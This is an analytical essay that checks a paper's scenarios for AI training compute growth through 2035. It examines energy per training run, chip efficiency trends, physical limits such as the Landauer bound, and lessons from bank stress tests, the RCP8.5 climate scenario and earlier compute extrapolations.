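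The range is therefore reasonable, though its upper end may be too low. But a run's energy use can grow faster than the total for all data centres only while its share of that total is small. If energy use per frontier run kept growing at its recent rate of 2.8× a year, it would rise from 83 GWh to about 880 TWh in 2035, nearly three quarters of the IEA's central projection for all data centres.

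### How fast efficiency has improved

Even if energy grows 100- to 1,000-fold, the Current scenario needs η to rise between 81-fold and 810-fold, or 1.6× to 2.1× a year.

Measured progress is slower. In its 2024 feasibility study, Epoch AI found that the peak performance per watt of chips used for training had improved about 1.28× a year since 2010. The 1.34× in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers whole installations, including servers and cooling, and has a 90% interval of 1.25× to 1.43×. Most of the gain came from adopting new chips, while better cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5% a year and have little room left to improve. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives the fastest of the recent estimates and covers only the leading chips.

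Jonathan Koomey found that computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years after that (cited in Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*).

| Trend or requirement | Growth in η per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used for AI training, 2010–2024 | 1.28× | 9-fold |
| Ten leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.34× | 14-fold |
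| Leading AI chips | 1.40× | 21-fold |
| Computers in general, 1946–2000 | 1.59× | 64-fold |
| Computers in general, after 2000 | 1.29× | 10-fold |
| Needed for Current | 1.6–2.1× | 80- to 800-fold |
| Needed for Better | 1.9–2.5× | 400- to 4,000-fold |
| Needed for Optimistic | 4.6–6.0× | 1 million- to 10 million-fold |

The table contradicts Sharma's claim that hardware progress at its past pace would be enough for the Current path. Recent trends fall short of even the lowest requirement by a factor of four to nine. The pace of the half-century before 2000, when engineers started from vacuum tubes, would also fall slightly short.

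Rubin appears less efficient than Blackwell at 4-bit arithmetic. This may be an artefact of Sharma's figures, but correcting for it still doesn't support the claim. In those figures, Blackwell's efficiency rises fivefold from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Sharma's own rule allows a two- to fourfold rise and a doubling is more usual. If efficiency doubles with each halving of precision, Blackwell would perform about 1.6×10^13 4-bit operations per joule, and Rubin's 2.5×10^13 would be 1.6 times as high. Over two years, that is a gain of 1.25× a year, in line with the slower estimates.

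The energy used per AI task has fallen much faster, by at least tenfold a year recently, according to the IEA. Much of that decline comes from software that answers the same question with fewer operations. Such software saves electricity, but it cannot help a developer reach 10^31.4 operations on a given supply of energy. It may instead make a run that large unnecessary.

### Does lower precision close the gap?

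The best defence of Sharma's claim is that the trends above mostly hold the number format constant, whereas developers can also save energy by training with shorter numbers. Sharma lists 4×10^12 operations per joule for 16-bit training on Blackwell and 1.8×10^13 for 4-bit training on Rubin. That is a 4.5-fold improvement in two years, or 2.1× a year, which would be enough for the Current scenario if it continued.

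Shorter numbers save energy in two ways. First, they take fewer steps to multiply. A simple circuit multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, which takes 256 steps for two 16-bit numbers and 16 steps for two 4-bit numbers. Second, the chip has fewer bits to move, and moving data uses a lot of energy. According to rough figures compiled by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), while fetching a single bit from external memory uses about 5,000. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as some 500 operations, which is why chips are designed to reuse each number many times.

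In practice, the gain is smaller. If moving to 4 bits brings another doubling on top of the one that Epoch AI expects from 8-bit training, the total gain over 16 bits is fourfold. Multiplied by the 21-fold gain from the fastest chip trend, this gives an 83-fold gain, which just meets the lowest requirement for Current. Sharma's conclusion can therefore still hold if leading chips keep improving 40% a year, 2026 runs used 16-bit arithmetic and 2035 runs use 4-bit throughout, and energy per run grows a thousandfold.

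This gain is available only once. A 4-bit format can represent 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit format, and can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit. Some developers already train partly in 8-bit, so they have less to gain. If the 2.1× annual gain between Blackwell and Rubin comes from changing the format, it cannot continue for long.

The bigger difficulty is that 4-bit and 16-bit operations each count as one FLOP but aren't equivalent. The 4-bit operation involves about a sixteenth as much basic arithmetic and gives a much coarser result. Developers can compensate by letting small groups of numbers share a scaling factor and by keeping the most sensitive steps in a longer format. If a model then learns as much as it would have from the same number of 16-bit operations, the two kinds are equally useful to the developer. If it needs twice as many 4-bit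 operations to learn the same thing, each is worth half as much. The right conversion factor depends on the model and the training method, so no single factor would work for every run.

As *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out, Epoch AI's database records training compute without regard to precision, so part of the past growth it shows comes from developers moving from 32-bit to 16-bit to 8-bit number formats. A forecaster who extends that growth can fairly count further reductions in precision, but the projected total for 2035 would then represent less computation than the same number of 16-bit operations.

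### How efficient was GPT-6 Astra?

All of these requirements start from Sharma's efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule for 2026. The estimates for GPT-6 Astra, about 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 or more Blackwell chips over 90 to 120 days, offer a way to check it. By Epoch AI's estimate, an H100 with its servers and cooling needs 2.4 times the power of the chip alone, so a one-kilowatt Blackwell might need 2.4 kilowatts in all and the cluster 0.24 gigawatts. Over 90 days the cluster would use 1.9×10^15 joules, which gives

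η = 10^27 / (1.9×10^15) ≈ 5×10^11 FLOP per joule

If the run lasted 120 days, the result is 4×10^11. Newer racks may need less equipment around each chip, and at 2 kilowatts per chip the range becomes about 5×10^11 to 6×10^11. Using more than 100,000 chips would lower these estimates. They are rough because the run's size and length are uncertain, but Sharma's value is probably too high by about a factor of two for a frontier training run.

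Sharma's own reasoning also supports a figure below 10^12. The paper describes 10^12 as roughly an order of magnitude below Blackwell's peak for 16-bit training, but its table lists that peak as 4×10^12, and an order of magnitude below that is 4×10^11.

Sharma's paper is further off on the energy of a 2026 run than on efficiency, because its anchor is also too low. GPT-6 Astra probably used 500 to 700 GWh, six to eight times the paper's 83 GWh. Using 83 GWh over three and a half months would take an average of only 33 megawatts, not much more than the 27 megawatts Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

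Starting from 5×10^11, a run that reaches the Current endpoint of 2.4×10^31 FLOP in 2035 would need the following:

| Progress from 2026 to 2035 | η in 2035 (FLOP per joule) | Energy (TWh) | Power for nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5×10^11 | 13,500 | 2,050 GW |
| 1.34× a year, same precision | 7×10^12 | 970 | 150 GW |
| 1.40× a year, same precision | 1×10^13 | 650 | 100 GW |
| 1.34× a year, and fourfold from lower precision | 3×10^13 | 240 | 37 GW |
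| 1.40× a year, and fourfold from lower precision | 4×10^13 | 160 | 25 GW |

In the IEA's central case, all data centres together draw an average of 137 gigawatts in 2035, which is less than the second row requires. The last two rows are more realistic. They require 25 to 37 gigawatts, close to what OpenAI says it wants by 2030, although the company would have to use all of it for one model. The Current endpoint is therefore conceivable, but mainly because a developer might devote far more energy to a run than Sharma allows. Efficiency gains at the observed pace would contribute much less than the paper assumes. The Better endpoint would need five times as much power in every row, or at least 125 gigawatts.

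### Two sets of efficiencies in one paper

The efficiencies used in Sharma's figure on computing capacity per person are lower than the split into energy and efficiency requires. They are about ten times too low for Current and Better, and at least a thousand times too low for Optimistic.

| Scenario | η in the per-person figure | Energy of the 2035 run at that η | η required by Sharma's split |
|---|---|---|---|
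| Current | 10^13 | 670 TWh | about 10^14 |
| Better | 10^14 | 340 TWh | about 10^15 |
| Optimistic | 10^15 | 83,000 TWh | 10^18 to 10^19 |

With the per-person efficiencies, the Better run would use half as much electricity as the Current run despite being larger, and the Optimistic run would use 2.5 times as much as the world generated in 2025. The 10^13 for Current is close to what measured trends would produce from Sharma's starting point. But the same trends apply to all three scenarios, and a larger training run does not make the chips a hundred times more efficient.

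Sharma puts the human brain's efficiency at 5×10^13 to 5×10^15 operations per joule. The Current scenario's 10^14 is already above the bottom of that range, and the Optimistic scenario requires at least 200 times the top. The paper's conclusion adds to the confusion by suggesting that the Optimistic path requires efficiency to approach the lower estimates for the brain.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0, whatever it was before, removes that entropy. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat:

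E ≥ k × T × ln 2

T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9×10^−21 joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5×10^20 erasures. Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961.

It cannot be compared directly with a figure in FLOP per joule, because a single operation erases many bits. If an operation erases b bits, the most that a joule can buy is

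η ≤ 3.5×10^20 / b

The Optimistic scenario needs 10^18 FLOP per joule if energy grows a thousandfold, which leaves enough energy to erase 350 bits per operation. If energy grows only a hundredfold, it needs 10^19 FLOP per joule, which leaves enough to erase 35.

The Landauer limit on operations per joule depends on how many bits each operation erases. Ho and colleagues estimate that a highly optimised 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch during each operation. A 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800, so about 480 would switch. If each switch erases one bit, the limit is about 1.2×10^19 operations per joule at 4 bits and 7×10^17 at 16 bits. Sharma writes that the required efficiency would approach or exceed the limit under any reasonable assumption. The requirement of 10^18 operations per joule exceeds the 16-bit limit but is twelve times below the 4-bit limit,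 so thermodynamics alone wouldn't rule it out at 4 bits.

### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Ordinary chips will stop becoming more efficient far short of the Landauer limit. Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors represent bits as electric charge and lose most of the energy stored in that charge as heat every time they switch. Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum efficiency of CMOS chips by adding up the minimum energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them.

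A transistor operating at the Landauer limit would be useless, because random thermal motion would keep flipping its bit. The estimate assumes that each reliable switch takes 3×10^−20 to 10^−18 joules, or about 10 to 350 times the limit, and that a 4-bit operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. The energy lost in the wires depends on their length, how much charge they hold per volt and the square of the voltage. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and the estimate allows this to fall to between 0.1 and 0.6. At much lower voltages, a transistor's on and off states become too similar for complicated circuits to work.

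Sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The paper divides this by 16 to get 2.9×10^14 for 16-bit operations, on the expectation that the energy cost of an ideal operation rises with the square of its precision. That is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. Even with the most favourable value for every input, the transistors alone would limit a chip to 1.1×10^18 4-bit operations per joule. The easiest version of the Optimistic scenario needs almost exactly that much, which leaves no allowance for wires, cooling or idle time.

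These ceilings are for a chip running at full speed, and real training runs are less efficient. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 5×10^11 FLOP per joule is about a quarter of a Blackwell chip's realistic 16-bit peak. At the same ratio, the ceiling for a whole training run would be about 7×10^13 FLOP per joule at 16 bits and 1.2×10^15 at 4 bits. With Sharma's thousandfold growth in energy, the Current scenario requires 8×10^13 FLOP per joule, Better requires 4×10^14 and Optimistic requires 10^18.

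If developers stayed with 16-bit arithmetic, chips would have to reach their estimated efficiency limit by 2035 to meet even the Current requirement. That limit is 200 times the efficiency of the H100, a 2022 chip, and at the observed pace of 1.34× a year, chips would not reach it until about 2040. At 4 bits, Current and Better both fall below the limit, but both require faster improvement than has been observed. Optimistic exceeds the limit by a factor of about 800, far more than the uncertainty in the estimate could explain.

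### Reversible computing and cold chips

Sharma suggests that the Optimistic scenario might become possible through some combination of reversible computing, operation below room temperature and very rapid construction.

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit because it doesn't erase information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs one, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, you can't tell which of three possible input pairs produced it, so information is lost. A reversible gate keeps enough extra output to reconstruct its inputs. The computer can then work out a result, copy it and run the calculation backwards to clear its memory without erasing bits.

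To save energy this way, the circuit also has to recover the charge it uses. An ordinary chip dumps it. Charging a wire gradually wastes less, and for a wire with resistance R and capacitance C_w, charged to voltage V over a time t much longer than R × C_w, the loss is approximately

E_lost ≈ (R × C_w / t) × C_w × V²

Taking twice as long halves the loss, but each chip then does half as much work in a given time. The Optimistic scenario needs as many operations as six trillion Blackwell chips would perform in nine months at full speed, and slower chips would have to be even more numerous. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate and note that these designs would require substantial changes to circuits.

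Cooling looks attractive because the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature. At 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, erasing a bit costs only about a quarter as much as at 300 K. But the heat then has to get from the cold chip to the warm surroundings, and it won't flow that way without a refrigerator. To remove heat Q from a chip at temperature T_cold and release it at T_room, even a perfect refrigerator needs

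W = Q × (T_room − T_cold) / T_cold

Adding this work to the original heat gives Q × T_room / T_cold. The least heat from one erasure is Q = k × T_cold × ln 2, so the total is

k × T_cold × ln 2 × (T_room / T_cold) = k × T_room × ln 2

The cold temperature cancels out, so the total equals the energy the erasure would take at room temperature. A perfect refrigerator uses 2.9 joules for every joule of heat it removes from a chip at 77 K, and real ones use several times more. Cold chips can still be worthwhile because they leak less current and their metal wires conduct better, but refrigeration cannot lower the Landauer limit for a computer on Earth once the refrigerator's own energy is counted.

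A computer in deep space could avoid this by radiating its heat directly into cold surroundings. But the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a radiator at 77 K would need about 230 times as much area per watt as one at 300 K.

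## What a physically implausible scenario is good for

At today's efficiency, the final training run on Sharma's Optimistic path would take as much energy as the world now uses in 480 years. Nobody will train that model, but the path is still useful because some conclusions depend only on the arithmetic, however unlikely the path is. An impossible scenario can show that a growth rate has to end, roughly when, and what would have to change for it to last longer. It does not predict what 2035 will look like, and most problems with extreme scenarios start when people treat them as forecasts.

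### Refuting a growth rate

The simplest use is a proof by contradiction. If compute grew 10× a year until 2035 while efficiency stayed at 10^12 FLOP per joule, training would require far more energy than humanity produces. At least one of these two assumptions is therefore false, though the arithmetic doesn't show which.

A much less extreme path leads to nearly the same contradiction. For one run in 2035 to need a full year of world primary energy (6.2×10^20 joules), starting from 3×10^14 joules in 2026, the growth factor has to be

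g = (6.2×10^20 / 3×10^14)^(1/9) ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. That rate is enough to show that efficiency cannot stay fixed while growth continues to 2035. Assuming 10× a year leaves more room for error in the inputs. At 5×, halving the starting value would keep the run within the world's energy supply, whereas at 10× the inputs would have to be wrong by a factor of 480.

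### Solving for the missing quantity

With Sharma's allowance for energy growth, the 10× path needs efficiency to rise by a factor of 10^6 to 10^7 by 2035. At the measured pace of 1.34× a year, it would rise by a factor of about 14. Anyone who defends the path therefore has to explain where another factor of at least 70,000 would come from, which is harder than predicting that hardware will improve.

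The same equation can be solved for other unknowns. If efficiency rises 14-fold, energy has to grow 70-million-fold, and the run needs about 35 years of world primary energy. Solving for the growth rate is more informative. If energy rises a thousandfold and efficiency 14-fold, compute can grow 14,000-fold over nine years, or 2.9× a year. That is less than a third of the Optimistic rate and below the Current scenario's 3.51×.

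### Dating the failure

If a run's energy use starts at E₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a limit L after

t = log(L / E₀) / log(g)

years. At fixed efficiency, energy grows as fast as compute. The 2026 run takes 83 GWh, and all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 5,800 times as much. The base-10 logarithm of 5,800 is 3.76. At 10× a year, log(g) is 1, so one run reaches that level after 3.8 years, around 2030. At 3.51× a year, log(g) is 0.545 and the wait is 6.9 years.

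| Limit | Multiple of the 2026 run | Reached at 10× | Reached at 4.2× | Reached at 3.51× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centres in 2025 | 5,800 | around 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Electricity generated worldwide in 2025 | 390,000 | 2031–32 | 2035 | 2036 |
| One year of world primary energy | 2.1 million | 2032 | 2036 | 2037–38 |

Errors in the limits change these dates little. A limit ten times higher delays the crossing by one year at 10× growth and by 22 months at 3.51×. Using the 415 TWh that Sharma cites for data centres in 2024, instead of the 2025 figure, moves the date in the first row by less than two months.

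The starting value matters more here because it is probably too low by a factor of six to eight. Starting from the 500 to 700 GWh estimated for GPT-6 Astra makes every date 9 to 11 months earlier if growth is 10× a year, and 17 to 20 months earlier if it is 3.51× a year.

Better hardware delays the crossings, but the delay is shorter when compute grows faster. On the fast path, if efficiency improves 1.34× a year, energy grows 7.5× a year instead of 10×, and a run reaches the primary-energy limit 11 months later. On the Current path, the same improvement delays that crossing by three and a half years.

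### Which limit comes first

Sorting the limits by when the scenario would reach them also shows which would come first. Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study gives several limits unrelated to total energy supply. On the 10× path, runs using 20 tokens per parameter would exhaust the distinct text on the indexed web by the middle of 2028. Before the end of that year, runs would pass 2×10^29 FLOP, the study's overall estimate of the largest feasible run in 2030. By the middle of 2029, they would need more chips than the study's median estimate for 2030. Other kinds of data might make up for the shortage of text, but it is harder to see how developers would get enough chips.

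World primary energy, the limit that makes the scenario look absurd, is the last one the scenario reaches. A more ordinary limit would have stopped the developer three or four years earlier.

The limits on efficiency would be reached in a similar order. If energy per training run grows a thousandfold by 2035, then by about 2030 or 2031 the 10× path requires more efficiency than ordinary chips are likely to reach, several years before Landauer's bound could matter.

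Sharma's formula has terms for energy and efficiency but none for chips, data or money. A stress test can only test assumptions that are in the model, so this one could not have shown that chip supply would limit compute before electricity supply does.

### Bounding what capacity can deliver

Sharma describes the Optimistic scenario as "an upper bound on what compute scaling alone can deliver". But the calculation uses no estimate of capacity, so the endpoint is an upper bound only in the sense that nobody will exceed it.

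A more useful bound starts from the energy. At 10^12 FLOP per joule:

| Energy given to one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| All data-centre electricity in 2035, in the IEA's central case | 10^30.6 |
| All electricity generated in 2025 | 10^32.1 |
| One year of world primary energy | 10^32.8 |

The first row is less than a fifth of the Current endpoint. So if hardware stopped improving, construction alone would not reach even the slowest of the three scenarios unless the industry built several times more than the IEA expects and used all of it to train one model.

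### A model that costs as much as the American economy

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this kind of argument with money instead of energy. They took the growth rate in training compute that OpenAI researchers had reported in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months (11.5× a year), and priced the resulting models at what Google charged for its AI chips. A petaFLOPS-day (8.64×10^19 FLOP) cost about $450 at full speed. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train, and a model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million.

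From there the projected cost of a single model quickly becomes absurd. By October 2022, it would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory. By May 2023 it would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, by October 2024 more than a year of the Apollo programme, and by June 2026 more than the US economy produces in a year.

Lohn and Musser then relaxed their assumptions to see whether the trend could survive. The last crossing moved to November 2026 if the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two. By their count of chips, a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by December 2025. If they had undercounted the chips tenfold, that would happen one year later. The logarithm is again why such large changes delay the dates so little.

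They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest and might already have broken. Had it continued, the trend would have implied a training run of about 5×10^30 FLOP in June 2026, about 5,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra.

Their other conclusion was that future progress would depend far more on algorithms and efficient hardware than on massive increases in compute, so governments should prioritize talent over computing power. The calculation supports this conclusion much less strongly than the first. Showing that compute cannot keep growing 11.5× a year does not rule out growth of 5× a year, which would multiply compute about 3,000-fold in five years.

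The growth rate also affects the date when training cost passes US output much more than chip prices do. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* took up the argument that growth far above Moore's law cannot last many years, but assumed that compute doubles every six months. Starting from GPT-3's $1.65 million at constant prices, the cost passes US output in early 2027 if compute doubles every 3.4 months, and around 2032 if it doubles every six.

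The same test applies to Sharma's 10× path. At fixed efficiency, the 2031 run would need 1.3 terawatts. At the Abilene campus's price per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $34 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year, so money would run out before primary energy did.

### How bank supervisors choose a disaster

Bank supervisors routinely use extreme scenarios and have rules about how extreme they should be. In the severely adverse scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, US unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by late 2027, share prices fall about 58% in three quarters and house prices fall 30%. The Federal Reserve estimates how much 32 large banks would lose in this scenario and uses the results to help set their capital requirements.

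All this is severe, but unemployment did reach 10% in 2009. Guides give ranges for many variables, and the Federal Reserve chose values in or near the most severe third of the range for some of them. It generally makes the scenario harsher when the economy is growing or asset prices have risen. The document also states several times that the scenarios, including the mild baseline, which follows the average of private forecasters, are not forecasts.

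A reverse stress test starts with a loss and works back to what could cause it. In 2026 the European Central Bank asked each of 110 banks to devise a geopolitical crisis that would lower its CET1 ratio, which compares a bank's best-quality capital with its risk-weighted assets, by three percentage points. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the median fall in European banking sectors that lost capital in a given year was 2.25 to 2.5 points, so three points was somewhat worse than a typical bad year. About a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict with the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The ECB was less interested in the size of the loss than in whether banks understood how a crisis could affect their business.

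Even in the ECB's reverse stress test, banks had to keep their scenarios "severe but plausible" (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes results of 2026 geopolitical risk reverse stress test*, 2026).

Sharma's scenario begins like the American test, by assuming a path and following it forward to a result. Its most useful step is closer to a reverse stress test, because it takes 10^35.5 FLOP as given and works back to the efficiency a developer would need. The weakness is that 10^35.5 FLOP is simply where a round growth rate leads after nine years. Nothing in particular happens at that level, whereas a bank that loses three points of capital is in trouble.

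A better reverse test would start from a meaningful failure, such as one run in 2035 needing all of the 1,200 TWh projected for data centres in the IEA's central case. Energy per run would then have grown 2,000-fold from GPT-6 Astra's 600 GWh, or 2.3× a year. With efficiency improving 1.34× a year, compute would have grown 3.1× a year. If the failure is instead one run needing a tenth of that electricity, compute would have grown 2.4× a year. A fourfold gain from lower-precision arithmetic would raise these compute growth rates to 3.6× and 2.8×.

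The Current rate of 3.51× comes close to exceeding the electricity supply in the IEA's projection, even with improving chips and shorter number formats. This is more useful than knowing that 10× is impossible, because people expect growth of around 3.5×. The IEA's projection may well be too low, but the test shows that it is the figure to debate.

The ECB also warns that if only statistically implausible shocks would make a bank lose the required capital, either its risks are low or its models are not sensitive enough. Similarly, in Sharma's analysis the two slower paths count as feasible and only the extreme one fails. An insensitive model is the likelier explanation, because the formula leaves out relevant limits.

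### When people take the worst case for the forecast

Climate researchers had a long dispute over an extreme scenario called RCP8.5. Published in 2011, it was a path for greenhouse gases that would trap an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. In it, global CO2 emissions tripled and coal use grew fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) puts it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy available at the time. Yet many people presented it as "business as usual", the most likely future if governments did nothing.

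Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The designers had warned against a related mistake. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* quotes them as saying that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other pathways because it rested on different assumptions about society and technology. The label stayed in use anyway, and Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes two senior scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, who insisted in 2021 that the description "remains 100% accurate".

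By then the criticism was several years old. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for such a path, and in 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. The climate science blog RealClimate replied that dropping the phrase "business as usual" was fine but not very substantive.

The designers of the next generation of scenarios have also dropped the extreme path. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) judge that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. Their new High scenario is meant to be as high as is plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood. They decline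 to give probabilities and admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement. That judgement also depends on the scenarios' assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy.

The final data came out in September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculates that the High scenario has about half the cumulative CO2 of SSP5-8.5 and leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C. The designers also dropped scenarios without any climate policy and state that the medium path is not the "most likely" one.

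Donald Trump announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Pielke, a long-standing critic, thinks the retired scenarios describe impossible futures and that research and policy based on them are unsound. In *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?* (Pielke, 2026), he has since objected that the replacement came without a formal analysis of its plausibility, and he tests it himself.

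The defence of RCP8.5 is better than these reactions suggest, because the scenario has uses that don't depend on how likely its emissions are. RealClimate's *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) points out that strong warming makes it easier to separate the climate's response from random weather. Researchers studying a world 3°C or 4°C warmer also needed enough model runs that reached those temperatures, and in practice only the highest scenario provided them. Modelled Greenland ice sheets melted more slowly than the real one even under RCP8.5, so exaggerated emissions could give a more realistic result.

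But RealClimate also concedes that banks and consultants treated such projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change often assumed a particular path was the most likely. Likelihood matters a great deal for those purposes. A city may be prudent to build a sea wall for the 90th percentile, but it should know that it is planning for the 90th percentile.

Sharma makes the same mistake of using a scenario that is meant to fail as evidence of what people could have. In the paper's figure on computing capacity per person, Sharma uses a version of the Optimistic scenario, with efficiency a thousand times today's, to conclude that 1% of the world's present energy could support more than one human-brain equivalent of computing for every person. Sharma infers from this that universal access to a continuously running AI assistant would be physically possible. With the 14-fold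 improvement that measured trends would give, the same 1% supports about 0.03 of a brain equivalent per person.

### Names and neighbours

The name "optimistic" may reasonably lead readers to think the scenario is possible with some luck. It also implies that more compute is good, which is a separate question. The new climate scenarios have names such as High, Medium and Low, after their emissions. The three paths here could similarly be called 3.5×, 4.2× and 10×. Neutral names wouldn't fully prevent misreading, though. RCP8.5 was named after a physical quantity, and people still called it "business as usual".

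An extreme path also makes the other paths look more moderate. The hundredfold rise in efficiency that Sharma requires for the Current path is faster than any recent hardware trend, but it seems restrained next to the millionfold rise required in an extreme scenario.

The climate dispute shows how large this distortion can be. The world's expected warming has fallen by about 1.7°C when measured from the old extreme scenario. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that to real progress. The rest comes from using a baseline that was never very likely. Similarly, the enormous gap between the 10× path and the other two is not evidence that the other two are easy.

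### What a stress test has to state

A reader first needs to know what limit counts as failure, stated as a number. "Physically infeasible" could mean using more electricity than data centres use or more energy than the world produces, and the 10× path reaches those limits more than two years apart. The author should also explain why the test is as severe as it is. If the rate was chosen just because it is a round number, saying so is enough.

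A stress test should also rule out rescues in advance, because a scenario cannot fail if an unquantified breakthrough can always save it. The ECB did not let banks assume any government support that had not already been approved. Sharma leaves open the possibility that a combination of reversible computing, cold chips and very rapid construction could rescue the Optimistic path, without estimating how much any of them could contribute.

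Finally, scenarios become outdated. According to RealClimate, updating the climate pathways seems to take a decade and should happen every year. Training compute grows so fast that a new frontier run can shift the starting point several-fold, so compute scenarios need updating at least once a year.

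## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Forecasters have been extrapolating training compute since 2018, long enough to check some of the results. OpenAI's trend from that year, extended to September 2026, gives a training run about half a million times larger than GPT-6 Astra's. The 2022 growth rate behind Sharma's Better scenario comes within a factor of 1.5 of Astra's compute. The paper that published this rate also contains other rates that did badly.

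### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the compute used for 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Compute for the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold in those five years. The line of best fit rose 11.5× a year, which OpenAI rounded to 10×. Sharma's Optimistic rate, now a stress test, is therefore close to the historical trend that OpenAI measured in 2018.

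OpenAI wrote in its post that past trends could not show how long this one would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. At the time, the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, and companies already owned far more chips for serving users. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was more definite in 2018, when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years".

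The trend can be extended from AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts its training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6×10^23 FLOP.

| Model | Release | Trend (FLOP) | Estimated actual compute (FLOP) | Trend too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9×10^25 | 3×10^23 | 280 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9×10^28 | 2×10^25 | 4,400 |
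| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3×10^31 | 5×10^26 | 55,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 5×10^32 | 10^27 | 480,000 |

The trend stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI published it. By 2023, the end of Brockman's five years, the projection was more than 1,000 times too high. Even at exactly 10× a year, the 2026 figure would be about 130,000 times too high. Lohn and Musser's figure for 2026 is smaller only because they drew the same trend about fifty times lower.

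A secret training run could hardly close the gap. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many runs of that size the largest site could complete each month, and expected the number to more than double by the end of 2026. Forty such runs a month for four months would total about 3×10^27 FLOP, and the 2018 trend would still be too high by five orders of magnitude.

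### How long could anyone pay for it?

Carey's analysis appeared in July 2018, two months after OpenAI's post. It used a doubling time of 3.5 months, so compute grew by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. The price of computation was falling by one order of magnitude every 4 to 12 years, or 0.08 to 0.25 a year. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising by

1.03 − 0.25 = 0.78 to 1.03 − 0.08 = 0.95 orders of magnitude a year.

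AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP. Companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government in 4.5 to 5.5. Carey's published times are up to half a year longer because of a small error in a formula. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper might add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last for at most 3.5 to 10 years, and called Brockman's statement a bold prediction.

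Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended long before training costs reached Carey's $20 billion limit for companies, so the limit was a poor estimate of when the trend would end. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, a fortieth of that limit. Carey's projection reached the limit in spring 2022, with a run of 1.1×10^27 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used about as much compute four and a half years later, and at Grok 4's price per operation it would have cost about $1 billion.

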